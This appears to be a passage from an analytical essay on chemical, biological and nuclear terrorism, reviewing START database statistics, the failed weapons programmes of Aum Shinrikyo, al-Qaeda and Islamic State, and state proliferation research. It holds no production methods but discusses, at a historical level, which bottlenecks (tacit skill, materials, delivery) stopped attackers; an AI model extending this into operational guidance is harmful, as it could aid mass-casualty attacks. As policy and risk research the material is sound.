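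Thirteen years without an attack using a live pathogen is only limited reassurance, because the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 13 per year, or about one attack every four years, and still be consistent with that gap. The same method gives the upper bound for pilots who have never crashed into a crowded place.

The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017. Delays in reporting may explain some of the apparent fall, because cases can take years to become public and START keeps adding old ones. But the delays would have to be severe to explain all of it. An earlier version of the database held 565 events up to 2020, an average of 18 a year, and extending it to 2024 added a net total of only 28, including any older cases found in the meantime.

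The fall in attacks is weak evidence of how many people want mass death, because a few organisations produced most of the peaks. Aum Shinrikyo accounts for the surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for the one in 2007, and Islamic State for the one between 2014 and 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks (43 per cent) took place during an insurgency, and every attack since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia. Binder argues that researchers have for decades wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists. An insurgent army that uses a chemical on enemy soldiers wants a military advantage, and it may have territory and money that a terrorist cell lacks.

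### Three numbers that can mislead

Binder's breakdown by ideology includes a column headed "success %". It is the number of attacks and attempted attacks divided by the number of events, so an attempt that hurt nobody counts as a success. These are some of the rows, with a plainer heading:

| Ideology | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share of events that reached an attack or attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
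| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |

The anti-abortion figure is high because START has no record of an anti-abortion plot that stopped before an attack, not because opponents of abortion were the most capable CBRN terrorists. Many of the 22 were probably vandalism, since the database includes 26 events involving butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that protesters used against abortion clinics in the 1990s. The right-wing figure is low because START knows of 20 plots that stopped early, which may be due as much to the police as to the plotters. When police watch a movement closely, they arrest people who are still only talking about an attack, and each arrest lowers the percentage.

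The share that "succeeds" also depends on what is counted. Ackerman and colleagues counted perpetrators instead of events, included criminals, and recorded the furthest point each perpetrator reached. On that measure, 60 per cent of the 163 perpetrators used a chemical or biological agent with some measurable effect, including 69 per cent of those who pursued chemical agents and 25 per cent of those who pursued biological ones. The researchers had expected more failures. They suggested that the share was high because attacks are reported more often than plots and because many of the attacks were crude.

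To test the second explanation, they looked at a set of more serious incidents in POICN and found that 46 per cent still ended in use. The definition of "serious" weakens this test by pushing the percentage up, because an incident could qualify by causing at least five casualties, which normally happens only if somebody has used the weapon.

The second misleading number is the share of attacks that killed someone. Binder gives it as 31.3 per cent, beside a count of 65 fatal attacks out of 284, which is 22.9 per cent. The count is a better guide than the printed percentage. The number of deaths is unknown for 28 attacks, and if all 28 were fatal, the share would rise to about 33 per cent.

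The third is the total number of deaths. The version of the database that ended in 2020 listed 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries, far more than the later version, even though the later one covers more years. The 980 probably includes everyone who died in the recorded events, whereas Binder's 546 includes only people known to have died from CBRN effects. In Iraq in 2007, for example, insurgents set off bombs that also released chlorine, and the explosions killed most of the victims. START may also have corrected old cases, and we can't tell from the published totals how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

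A few events also strongly affect these totals. In the older version, 19 events in Cambodia killed an average of 12 people each, about 230 in all, or nearly a quarter of the 980 deaths. NDU Press lists a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian guerrilla movement, among a handful of large cases where either the casualty count or the perpetrators' intention is in doubt. Biological events killed only 19 people in 31 years.

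### How much skill the plotters had

Binder concludes that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience, even those whose attacks succeeded. If so, limited capability has held back most of the people who tried. The data behind this conclusion are thin, though. START could not determine the education level of 393 of the 541 people in the actor database.

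Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, 38 had stopped at high school and 5 had less schooling than that. The 71 per cent who had been to university are weak evidence against a lack of skill, because reporters are more likely to mention that a suspect has a doctorate than that he doesn't, and a degree in an unrelated subject is little help with a weapon. Among all 541, the share with postgraduate education could be anywhere from 10 to 83 per cent. Binder's conclusion should therefore be treated as an informed judgement from reading hundreds of cases rather than a measurement.

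Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared extremists in the United States with people who had pursued chemical or biological weapons, in a study reported by Maryland Today. They found no evidence that education affected whether an extremist pursued such weapons. This is relevant to Amodei's suggestion that ability and destructive motive are negatively correlated, but it can't settle it, because everyone in the comparison was already an extremist or a plotter. The finding also doesn't show whether education affects who succeeds.

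Binder is more definite about biological weapons, finding that sophisticated pursuit or use is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders. The anthrax letters fit that description if Bruce Ivins sent them. Aum Shinrikyo fits it less well, since it was neither an insider nor an ordinary criminal group, and its scientifically trained members pursued biological agents in the early 1990s. The finding makes more sense if "sophisticated" refers to what the work achieved rather than the effort put into it.

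Ordinary criminals provide the strongest evidence that people can carry out deadly plots without ideology or advanced training. In the actor database, twelve people acting alone carried out plots that each killed at least five people, and all twelve had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not. Together they killed 203 people, an average of 17 each. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14, although it also injured a great many people.

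These cases show that a person can kill several people with a chemical or a toxin without an ideology or a scientific education, but either may still matter for killing thousands. Binder doesn't break down the 203 deaths, and some such killers poison their victims one at a time over years, which can produce a high death toll without any large attack. Ackerman and colleagues found one lone poisoner who had been active for three decades.

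The criminal database also shows that a high casualty count is poor evidence of serious destructive intent. Its 71 events, 48 of which were attacks or attempts, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. That is about 66 injuries per attack, roughly three times the figure for ideological attacks. The comparison is unfair because the researchers deliberately added some notable older cases, which raises the average. But some of the worst events were caused by people who didn't intend them. Binder attributes part of the harm to ignorance or indifference, and notes that many offenders harmed the public to punish an employer or a business rival.

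Insiders appear often in these cases. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal organisation in Hawaii released an irritant chemical in nightclubs five times, using materials from a legitimate business that was part of the organisation. Nobody had published a count of the injured, even after a long trial.

### What people did after giving up

Binder thinks plots that failed or were abandoned may reveal more about capability than successful attacks do. START has identified 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned. In 12 of these (37.5 per cent), they then planned an attack with conventional weapons.

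In 2016, a British couple planned to use a poison and then turned to a bomb. The following year, a cell in Sydney, under instructions from Islamic State, gave up on a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell returned to the chemical plan, and the authorities stopped it.

In these 12 cases the plotters still wanted to kill after they dropped the CBRN weapon, so a loss of intent can't fully explain why they abandoned it. Difficulty is the obvious alternative, but START doesn't know why most of them gave up, and some may have decided that a bomb was quicker or less likely to attract attention. The other 20 may not have renounced violence either, since their later plans may never have come to light.

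Binder adds that some people who carried out conventional attacks may have looked into CBRN weapons first and left no trace. If there are many of them, lack of capability has stopped more people than the database suggests. Switching to conventional weapons also creates a problem for the police, because a working bomb kills more people than a failed poison. Binder can therefore imagine a government choosing not to push plotters from poison to bombs.

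*CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* identifies searches and surveillance as frequent reasons that plots were foiled, though in many cases the reason is unknown. Ackerman and colleagues also found that police intervention was the main recorded reason for failure. They warn that this may be an illusion, because an arrest makes the news while a plotter who loses interest usually doesn't. Of 63 perpetrators whose start and end dates were clear, more than half were active for less than a year, which left little time to catch them.

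### Which groups pursue these weapons

Several researchers have used the databases to study what distinguishes groups that pursue CBRN weapons, and they disagree about the role of religion. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, found no significant link between religious ideology and pursuit. Groups were more likely to pursue these weapons if they had alliances with other groups or were based in an authoritarian country with relatively strong connections to the global economy. McCann (2021), in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, found that the strongest predictors included having an Islamic ideology and being an individual rather than a group.

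The findings may differ partly because the 2012 study covered only organisations, while McCann included people acting alone. Police and reporters have also paid special attention to Islamist plots since 2001, which would make those plots more likely to enter the data. Neither study can rule out this bias using public sources alone.

Asal and colleagues later studied the behavior of 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012, as well as their size and beliefs. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. The researchers think both kinds of act show a willingness to shock people by breaking taboos. If so, the weapons appeal to such groups because they frighten people, as Jenkins argued about nuclear weapons.

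Another study of insurgents, a research brief from START, found that the groups most likely to pursue CBRN weapons had killed many people, had many allies and were based in wealthy countries. But these factors did not necessarily predict which groups acquired a weapon. This roughly fits the idea that ambition determines who tries and something else determines who succeeds, but the evidence is weak because so few groups have acquired such weapons that a study could easily miss a real effect.

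### What never reaches the databases

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but accounts for 21 per cent of the events, 35 per cent of the actors and 62 per cent of the criminal cases. Binder thinks this is probably because American courts publish more than courts elsewhere, although Americans might be unusually interested in these weapons. The difference in publishing would also explain why the American share is highest for criminal cases, where researchers depend most on court records.

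The data can depend heavily on a single announcement, as it does for China. The Chinese government has reported 24 events since 1990, and one group was responsible for 22 of them, all in 1998. Without the announcement of those 22, China would barely appear in the database, and 1998 would look unremarkable.

Databases can also miss attacks that nobody recognises as attacks. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first thought it was an ordinary outbreak. The event database omits this case only because it happened before 1990, but it could be missing similar later attacks that were never recognised.

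Secret plots are a bigger gap in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that the public learns of every attack but only one in ten of the plots that stop earlier. There would then be about 3,090 such plots instead of 309, and the 284 attacks would make up about 8 per cent of events instead of 48. That would suggest that many more people had tried and that the barriers were much higher. Governments may have a better idea of the true ratio from classified files, but START's researchers cannot see them.

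Even a complete record of plots would omit people who never started one because they thought such weapons were beyond their abilities. START's files include only people who thought a CBRN weapon was at least worth discussing, so the files can't be used to estimate how many others would have been interested if the weapons had seemed attainable.

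## Why determined groups failed

START's databases cover hundreds of plots but record little about what happened inside each one. Researchers know more about Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State, thanks to prisoners, defectors and captured documents. All three groups had money, members and years to pursue CBRN weapons, but none caused a catastrophe with one.

### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted and what it had

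Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partially blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Asahara first taught that he and his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

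Accounts differ slightly on the war Asahara hoped to start. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an apocalyptic war from which he would emerge as a new Christ, while *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* describes a plan for war between Japan and the United States and the fall of the Japanese government. He expected his followers to survive, so he did not aim to kill everyone, but his case is still among the clearest examples of serious destructive intent in the record.

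Few violent non-state groups have been as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. An anonymous leader of the cult put its wealth at $1.5 billion, according to Maurus, Ortiz and Haytasingh (2013), in *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Elam, Aum Shinrikyo, al Qaeda*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School. The money came from members' savings, a computer business, restaurants and extortion. One weapons plant cost $10 million. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) puts the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction in the tens of millions of dollars, and the total may have been about $60 million. If that figure and the $1.5 billion are both right, the cult spent about 4 per cent of its wealth on these weapons, so a lack of money can't explain why it failed.

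Aum Shinrikyo also had many members, roughly 10,000 in Japan and three times as many in Russia, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996). But by Bleek's account, only about a dozen people, all from Asahara's inner circle, carried out the killings and the chemical and biological attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

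In the roughly five years from the election to March 1995, the cult released biological material several times, but no human illness is known to have resulted. It did much more harm with chemicals. Its two sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and made thousands ill. Older sources count 12 or 13 deaths on the subway, while Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons* counts 14. The number of injured is less certain. Maurus and colleagues list more than 5,000 people with injuries or symptoms, but nobody can tell how many of them the gas affected.

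Asahara wanted an apocalypse, but his two deadliest attacks were meant to protect his organisation, not to start his war. Maurus and colleagues report that he ordered the Matsumoto attack to kill three judges who were about to rule against the cult in a land dispute, and the subway attack to head off a police raid. Anyone who inferred his aims from those two attacks alone would have thought he was more like a gangster.

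### What the cult's leaders told researchers

Much of what researchers know about Aum's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical programme because only that programme had hurt people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes that apparently nobody had questioned these members in detail about the biological programme before.

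This is unusually direct evidence, but the prisoners were recalling events from well over a decade earlier, and some were under a death sentence, which may have affected what they said. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge gaps and uncertainties. Japan hanged Asahara and six other members in July 2018 (The Strategist, *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, 2018), so researchers can no longer question them about those gaps.

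*New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the ten conclusions of the CNAS study of the cult. The first is that the cult's biological programme failed, while its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. Several others concern how the cult ran its programmes.

The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which helped to keep it secret but limited the programmes to very few people's skills. The inner circle was a dozen people out of 10,000 Japanese members, and a specialist outside it could contribute fully only if the leaders told him about the secret work. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skill.

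Asahara's authority made it easy to start and fund a programme, but it also gave control of money and decisions to people with poor judgement about the work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that project leaders often exaggerated their progress to please him. These exaggerations would have given him little reason to replace them.

The police hindered Aum less than one might expect. They had evidence that the group was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, according to the columnist David Ignatius, whom Wittes quotes. Maurus and colleagues add that the authorities were wary of seeming to persecute a religion.

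Even so, fear of the police delayed the cult's weapons work. In autumn 1990 police who did not know about the weapons arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase. According to a key member, the leadership took this to mean that a raid was imminent, and the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Aum did not revive the biological work until 1992, and so lost between one and two of its five years. At the study's launch, Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

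Spreading the agents was also difficult, and Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to find it difficult too. Bleek considers this the second hurdle for a biological attack, after obtaining a dangerous agent. He thinks Aum most likely failed to obtain one, which would explain why its biological attacks harmed nobody, regardless of how well it spread the material.

### Haste, leadership or lack of knowledge

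Haste is probably the best explanation for the low death toll on the subway. Asahara wanted to act before the police did, and *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* describes the sarin as "hastily produced". Maurus and colleagues write that the cult could not use its main plant for the rushed job. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, the attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the sarin had been of higher quality and the cult had spread it less crudely.

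That estimate doesn't mean tens of thousands of deaths, because "casualties" normally includes the injured, of whom there were already thousands. It also assumes that the cult would have solved both production and delivery, but more time for production would not necessarily have made delivery work. The Matsumoto attack nine months earlier, when the cult was not rushing to act before the police did, killed seven people by the count at the time. The settings were too different for a strict comparison, but Matsumoto provides no evidence that Aum would have killed thousands if it had not been rushed.

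Haste also can't account for the biological programme, which failed repeatedly between 1990 and 1993, long before the last rush.

*Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) argues that unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership held back the cult's engineering despite its wealth. There is plenty of evidence for this. Members went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. Laser Wars reports that a cult agent was still negotiating to buy an industrial laser days before the subway attack. Bleek also describes short attention spans and a habit of neglecting technical problems.

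Asahara led both the chemical and the biological programme, with the same money, secrecy and flatterers. Bad leadership may have made both worse, but it can't by itself explain why only the chemical programme produced a weapon that killed.

Knowledge, especially the tacit kind that comes with practice, explains the difference better. Global Security Newswire quotes Danzig as saying "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist works with familiar procedures. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, so he had an advanced scientific education but little experience with the organisms the cult chose.

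Danzig and colleagues call the reasons for the disparity complex, and one of them is that the cult could more easily get what it needed for chemical work. It may also have recruited a better chemist than biologist by chance. With only one group and two programmes to compare, nobody can fully separate the effects of the subject's difficulty from those of the talent of each programme's leader.

The most plausible account is that the biological programme failed for lack of hands-on skill, and that the leadership's isolation kept anyone from correcting the problem. The chemical programme did work, but haste reduced the casualties it caused, though any estimate of how much is a guess.

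Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome whatever stopped it, something else would have stopped it. Removing a single bottleneck would therefore have changed little for a group like Aum. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack takes four independent steps and a group has a 30 per cent chance of managing each one. Its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 per cent. Help that made one step certain would raise the chance only to 2.7 per cent, but help that made three steps certain would raise it to 30 per cent.

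A later group could succeed where Aum failed. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty, and another group may make fewer mistakes. Danzig and colleagues were struck by the cult's persistence through accidents and repeated failures, and they treat a failed attempt as a warning that the same people may succeed later. Asahara, however, decided that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

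### How much al-Qaeda's leaders wanted these weapons

Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, believed the American warnings about biological weapons. He wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of the weapons' destructive power after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they could be made easily and cheaply. Dass reports this in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda's and Islamic State's programmes.

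Dass describes al-Qaeda's reasons for wanting CBRN weapons as rational rather than apocalyptic. Its leaders justified the weapons first as self-defence, then as a deterrent against American and Israeli arsenals, and later as retribution. In 1998 Osama bin Laden declared that acquiring them was a religious duty. In 2003 a Saudi cleric ruled that Muslims could use them against the West in retaliation, which removed any remaining religious obstacle.

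Bin Laden had doubts, though they were practical, not moral. His biographer Peter Bergen, whom Dass quotes, writes that bin Laden was wary of using such weapons because of how it would look in the media and to ordinary Muslims. The need for public support restrained even a man who had ordered the September 11 attacks. Zawahiri was more willing, and most of the chemical and biological work began after his group merged with al-Qaeda in 1998.

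Al-Qaeda's weapons programme consisted of several separate projects. The nuclear effort began around 1993 or 1994 and, by Dass's account, never got beyond trying to buy material. A founding member of al-Qaeda testified about a $1.5 million uranium deal, but its outcome is unknown. Al-Qaeda's leaders sometimes claimed to have a nuclear device. Aimen Dean, who worked on the weapons programme before he became a British agent, believed this was disinformation meant to keep the Americans uncertain.

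Zawahiri personally controlled an anthrax project that began in 1999. The first scientist he engaged never obtained the pathogen. The second was still working when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in October 2001 and the project collapsed. The second scientist tried to revive it in Indonesia, but the person he needed at a microbiology institute refused to help.

Al-Qaeda budgeted $2,000 to $4,000 for cruder poisons. The 9/11 Commission later estimated that the September 11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, at least a hundred times as much. The one poisons camp about which much is public had four or five trainees at a time. If al-Qaeda had expected its poisons to kill thousands, it would surely have spent more on them. The alleged uranium deal suggests that its leaders' enthusiasm depended on the weapon, and that they would have paid much more for a nuclear one.

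Dass attributes al-Qaeda's failure mainly to a lack of technical capability and the difficulty of getting materials. His model of CBRN use requires committed leaders, materials and technical skill, and a group with all three still needs an opportunity. But the requirements affect one another. A few thousand dollars and five trainees provide little expertise, so al-Qaeda may have lacked skill partly because its leaders didn't care enough to pay for it. They may equally have paid so little because they doubted the project would work. The invasion makes the cause of the failure harder to determine, since nobody knows what the anthrax project would have achieved with another five years.

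### Islamic State used chemicals as one more battlefield weapon

Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, had learned about poisons while training with al-Qaeda's weapons specialist in Afghanistan. His followers carried out the chlorine bombings of 2006 and 2007. Dass counts these bombings as Islamic State's and therefore concludes that al-Qaeda has never successfully used a CBRN agent. Counting them as al-Qaeda's would reverse that conclusion, which therefore depends as much on how researchers label organisations as on what al-Qaeda could do.

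By 2014 Islamic State held territory, including Mosul, a city with laboratories and industrial chemicals. Aum and al-Qaeda had no such territory. Islamic State also appealed for scientists to join. The size and budget of its chemical programme remain unknown. Between 2014 and 2017 it carried out 76 chemical attacks, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. At least 28 of them used chlorine and 17 used sulphur mustard, a blistering agent the group made itself.

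No other group has carried out nearly as many chemical attacks. But the mustard was of low quality, and Dass finds that the attacks never did substantial physical harm to the group's opponents. Suleiman Daoud al-Afari, who ran the programme in 2015 and 2016, said it existed to defend territory and frighten enemy troops: "It was more about creating horror." He had an interest in playing down his own work, but the results fit his description.

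Islamic State's leaders may also have cared little about chemical weapons. Dass suggests that the chemical programme may have been a low-priority pet project of a few people, and he finds no evidence of a biological or nuclear programme. The group publicised its victories and its drones but said very little about chemical weapons. That is weak evidence of indifference, though, because a group may also keep quiet about a weapon that disappoints it.

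Islamic State members tried to make up for the lack of skilled people abroad by coaching recruits remotely. In 2017, members in Syria sent instructions by message to a Sydney cell that was planning a chemical attack. A man arrested in Cologne in 2018 had also received advice by message and had already produced some toxin. Remote instruction can apparently help a novice make some progress towards a crude poison, but police stopped both plots, and neither weapon was of a kind that could kill a city's population.

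The chemical programme ended with the loss of Mosul in 2017. Dass, writing in about 2021, found no evidence that either group had revived one. He thought small attacks by individuals or autonomous cells were more likely than large, centrally directed ones.

### Whether terrorists simply prefer guns and bombs

On this evidence, al-Qaeda and Islamic State mostly chose conventional weapons. Hoffman (2014), in *Low-Tech Terrorism*, argues that this is the normal pattern. Terrorists have relied on the gun and the bomb for more than a century because both are easy and cheap to use. They prefer familiar weapons with modest but dependable results to exotic ones that might fail. Hoffman cites Jenkins's 1985 remark that terrorists appear "more imitative than innovative". When they do innovate, they usually adapt an existing tactic, as the September 11 hijackers did.

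He also thinks CBRN weapons have disappointed nearly everyone who has used them, including armies. Gas caused 5 per cent of casualties in the First World War, and chemical weapons caused less than 1 per cent of Iran's 600,000 deaths in its war with Iraq. When the Tamil Tigers, an insurgent group in Sri Lanka, used chlorine against an army base in 1990, the wind blew it back over their own lines. Maurus and colleagues note that the Tigers later gave up chemical weapons.

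If Aum spent $60 million on its weapons, its two gas attacks, which killed about 20 people, cost about $3 million per death. The September 11 plotters spent less than $200 for each of the nearly 3,000 people they killed. After 2001, prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years, as *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* recounts, but no such attack occurred.

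The best objection to Hoffman comes from his own suggestion that terrorists may be conservative about weapons because nuclear material is hard to obtain and chemical and biological agents are hard to make and spread. If so, their preference results from limited capability and could change if those tasks became easier.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group wants to kill as many people as possible. It thinks a bomb has an 80 per cent chance of killing 20 people, and an unfamiliar weapon a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000. The expected toll is 16 deaths for the bomb and 10 for the other weapon, so the group builds a bomb. If the unfamiliar weapon's chance rose to 5 per cent, its expected toll would rise to 50 and the group would switch, even though its goal had not changed. An observer who had watched the group use bombs for 20 years would have wrongly concluded that it had a fixed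 preference for them, when it had chosen them for their expected toll.

Real groups care about more than the expected number of deaths. A group that can't risk a public failure, or that fears losing supporters, might keep to the bomb even at 5 per cent. Bin Laden worried about losing the support of ordinary Muslims, and making the weapon easier to build would not have removed that worry.

Islamic State is the closest thing to a test, because chemical weapons became easier for the group to make when it captured territory. Its members took them up readily and used them dozens of times, which supports the reply to Hoffman. But they used them as a supplement to conventional weapons and went back to bombs alone when they lost the territory, as Hoffman would expect. The group had only crude chemicals, so its record doesn't show what it would have done with a weapon that was both easy to make and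 far deadlier than a bomb.

Aum is the worst fit for Hoffman's pattern of terrorists preferring guns and bombs. It bought assault rifles and a military helicopter but still worked for years on exotic weapons. Danzig and colleagues found no evident resistance within the cult to moving from conventional weapons to chemicals and pathogens. Its leader believed in an apocalypse, so guns may have been too limited for his aims, however reliable they were. A preference for guns and bombs therefore offers the least protection against people with the largest aims.

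### Which bottleneck stopped each group

Three failures are too few to establish how often such groups fail. If each group had a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, all three would still fail about one time in 20, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Islamic State inherited people, ideas and religious rulings from al-Qaeda. Researchers study these three groups because the groups tried hard and left evidence, so we can't infer from them how common such ambitions are.

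Nobody can isolate a single cause of failure either, because each group faced several bottlenecks at once and its history can't be rerun with one of them removed. The table lists the causes that investigators and scholars identify, and marks a cause "disputed" where they disagree or where the evidence supports more than one reading.

| Bottleneck | Aum Shinrikyo | Al-Qaeda | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
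| Leaders' commitment | Not a limit | Disputed: bin Laden was wary and Zawahiri keen, while Dass puts most weight on capability | Disputed: possibly a low-priority project, yet 76 attacks |
| Knowledge and hands-on skill | Disputed: central for Bleek on biological work, while Nehorayoff and colleagues stress leadership in nuclear and chemical work | Main limit, according to Dass, but small budgets may explain part of it | Limited the quality of the weapons |
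| Materials | A limit on biological and nuclear work, much less on chemical work | Stopped the nuclear effort and the first anthrax attempt | Little limit on chemical work |
| Organisation | Leaders exaggerated progress and misdirected resources | Small, separate projects with few staff | Unclear, because the programme's size is unknown |
| Secrecy | Kept most members' skills out of the programmes | Strict separation of the anthrax project, with unclear effects | Less of a limit while it held territory |
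| Delivery | A limit on both chemical and biological attacks | Hardly tested, since few projects got that far | Improved over time, with little physical effect |
| Outside pressure | Disputed: police were lax, but fear of them halted work and hurried the last attack | Invasion ended the anthrax project in Afghanistan | Military defeat ended the programme |

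## State weapons programmes

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had to work in secret and learn as they went. A government that wants CBRN weapons can hire thousands of specialists, build its own laboratories and work for decades without fear of its own police. State programmes therefore show what remains difficult even with ample money, staff and territory. They also show how many governments could have had such weapons but decided against them.

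### How many states tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Ten acquired weapons they could deliver: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, puts the number that launched a programme at 17, while the James Martin Center, its co-publisher, gives Bleek's figure as 16. On either count, about six in ten of the countries that launched a programme acquired weapons, compared with a third of those that explored one. More than 150 other countries have no known history of exploring one.

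Researchers disagree about what counts as a programme. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke leave out Australia because it took part in a British project and did not run its own. They also leave out Egypt because it failed to acquire what it needed to turn its nuclear ambitions of the late 1950s and 1960s into a programme. But excluding countries that wanted a bomb and couldn't get the means makes a failure of capability look like a lack of intent. It also overstates how often countries that tried to build a bomb succeeded.

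Far more countries have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons than have had programmes. Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cite a study of 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing such weapons since 1915. The study found that 18 of them, about two in five, probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one, though some of those 23 are doubtful.

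During the Second World War, Allied intelligence concluded that Germany must have biological weapons, because it had many skilled biologists and an increasingly desperate leadership. Hitler had in fact banned them, but fear of a German programme helped to start the American one. Outsiders have also missed real programmes. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, a briefing from the US National Defense University, notes that many were so small that outsiders identified them only after they had ended.

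Most of these programmes were short-lived and aimed at sabotage, assassination or limited battlefield use. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) counts only two countries known to have had sophisticated weapons that could cause mass casualties over a large area. These were presumably the United States and the Soviet Union, which Carus describes as having the largest and most advanced programmes. Almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians, killed by Japanese forces in the years up to 1945. Known use since then has been rare and crude, and there is no good evidence that either superpower ever used its most destructive biological weapons. Like the airline pilots, governments able to kill very large numbers of people have seldom done so.

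### Whether states lacked the wish or the means

Political scientists divide explanations for the spread of nuclear weapons into demand, meaning whether a government wants the bomb, and supply, meaning whether it can get one. Scott Sagan's account of demand, from the 1990s, is the best known. It holds that a government may want the bomb because it protects against a rival, because politicians, officers or scientists at home gain from it, or because it brings prestige. A country with none of these reasons may not build the bomb even if it could.

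The number of countries that could have built nuclear weapons but didn't supports this view. By one count, 31 countries developed the capacity to build them between 1939 and 2012, and only ten did so. (Bleek's list also has 31 countries, but this is a coincidence, because his includes countries that explored the idea without acquiring the capacity.)

South Africa is the clearest example of a state reversing a weapons programme. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and revealed their existence in 1993. Sagan pointed out that the motive is debatable. The threat to South Africa had shrunk as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, but the white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from a future government led by the African National Congress. Either way, the government gave up the weapons for political reasons after it had overcome every technical barrier.

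Supply-side researchers reply that a state that wants the bomb is unlikely to get it without facilities and people who can run them. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements. Countries that received such help were more likely to start and to complete a weapons programme, especially if they faced a security threat. If the help caused this, some governments came to want the bomb because it had become easier to build, so supply and demand aren't independent.

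It is hard to show that the help was the cause, though. In 2009 Matthew Kroenig argued that a state's ability to acquire nuclear weapons depends on whether other countries give it sensitive nuclear assistance. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler reanalysed his evidence in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, using fuller measures of each state's own capacity, and overturned the result. This may be because suppliers tend to help countries that are already capable. The reanalysis is evidence against foreign help being the decisive factor, but it doesn't establish how much a country's own capacity matters.

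*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) challenges the supply-side argument more directly. It finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that these programmes create political obstacles to doing so. It may conflict with *Spreading Temptation* partly because the two papers measure different things, since a country can sign a cooperation agreement without building a power station.

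Gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, offer a better test of whether controls on technology were what held most states back. If they were, countries that tried to develop centrifuges by themselves should usually have failed. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the history of centrifuge development in about 20 countries. In 2014 he reported that many had succeeded with small teams, modest resources and little or no foreign help. He concluded that supply controls could not reliably stop a determined state, and that policy had to address why states want the bomb.

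Kemp's evidence supports the demand-side explanation, at least for countries with some industry. But governments that expected to fail may never have tried, and enriching uranium is only part of making a weapon.

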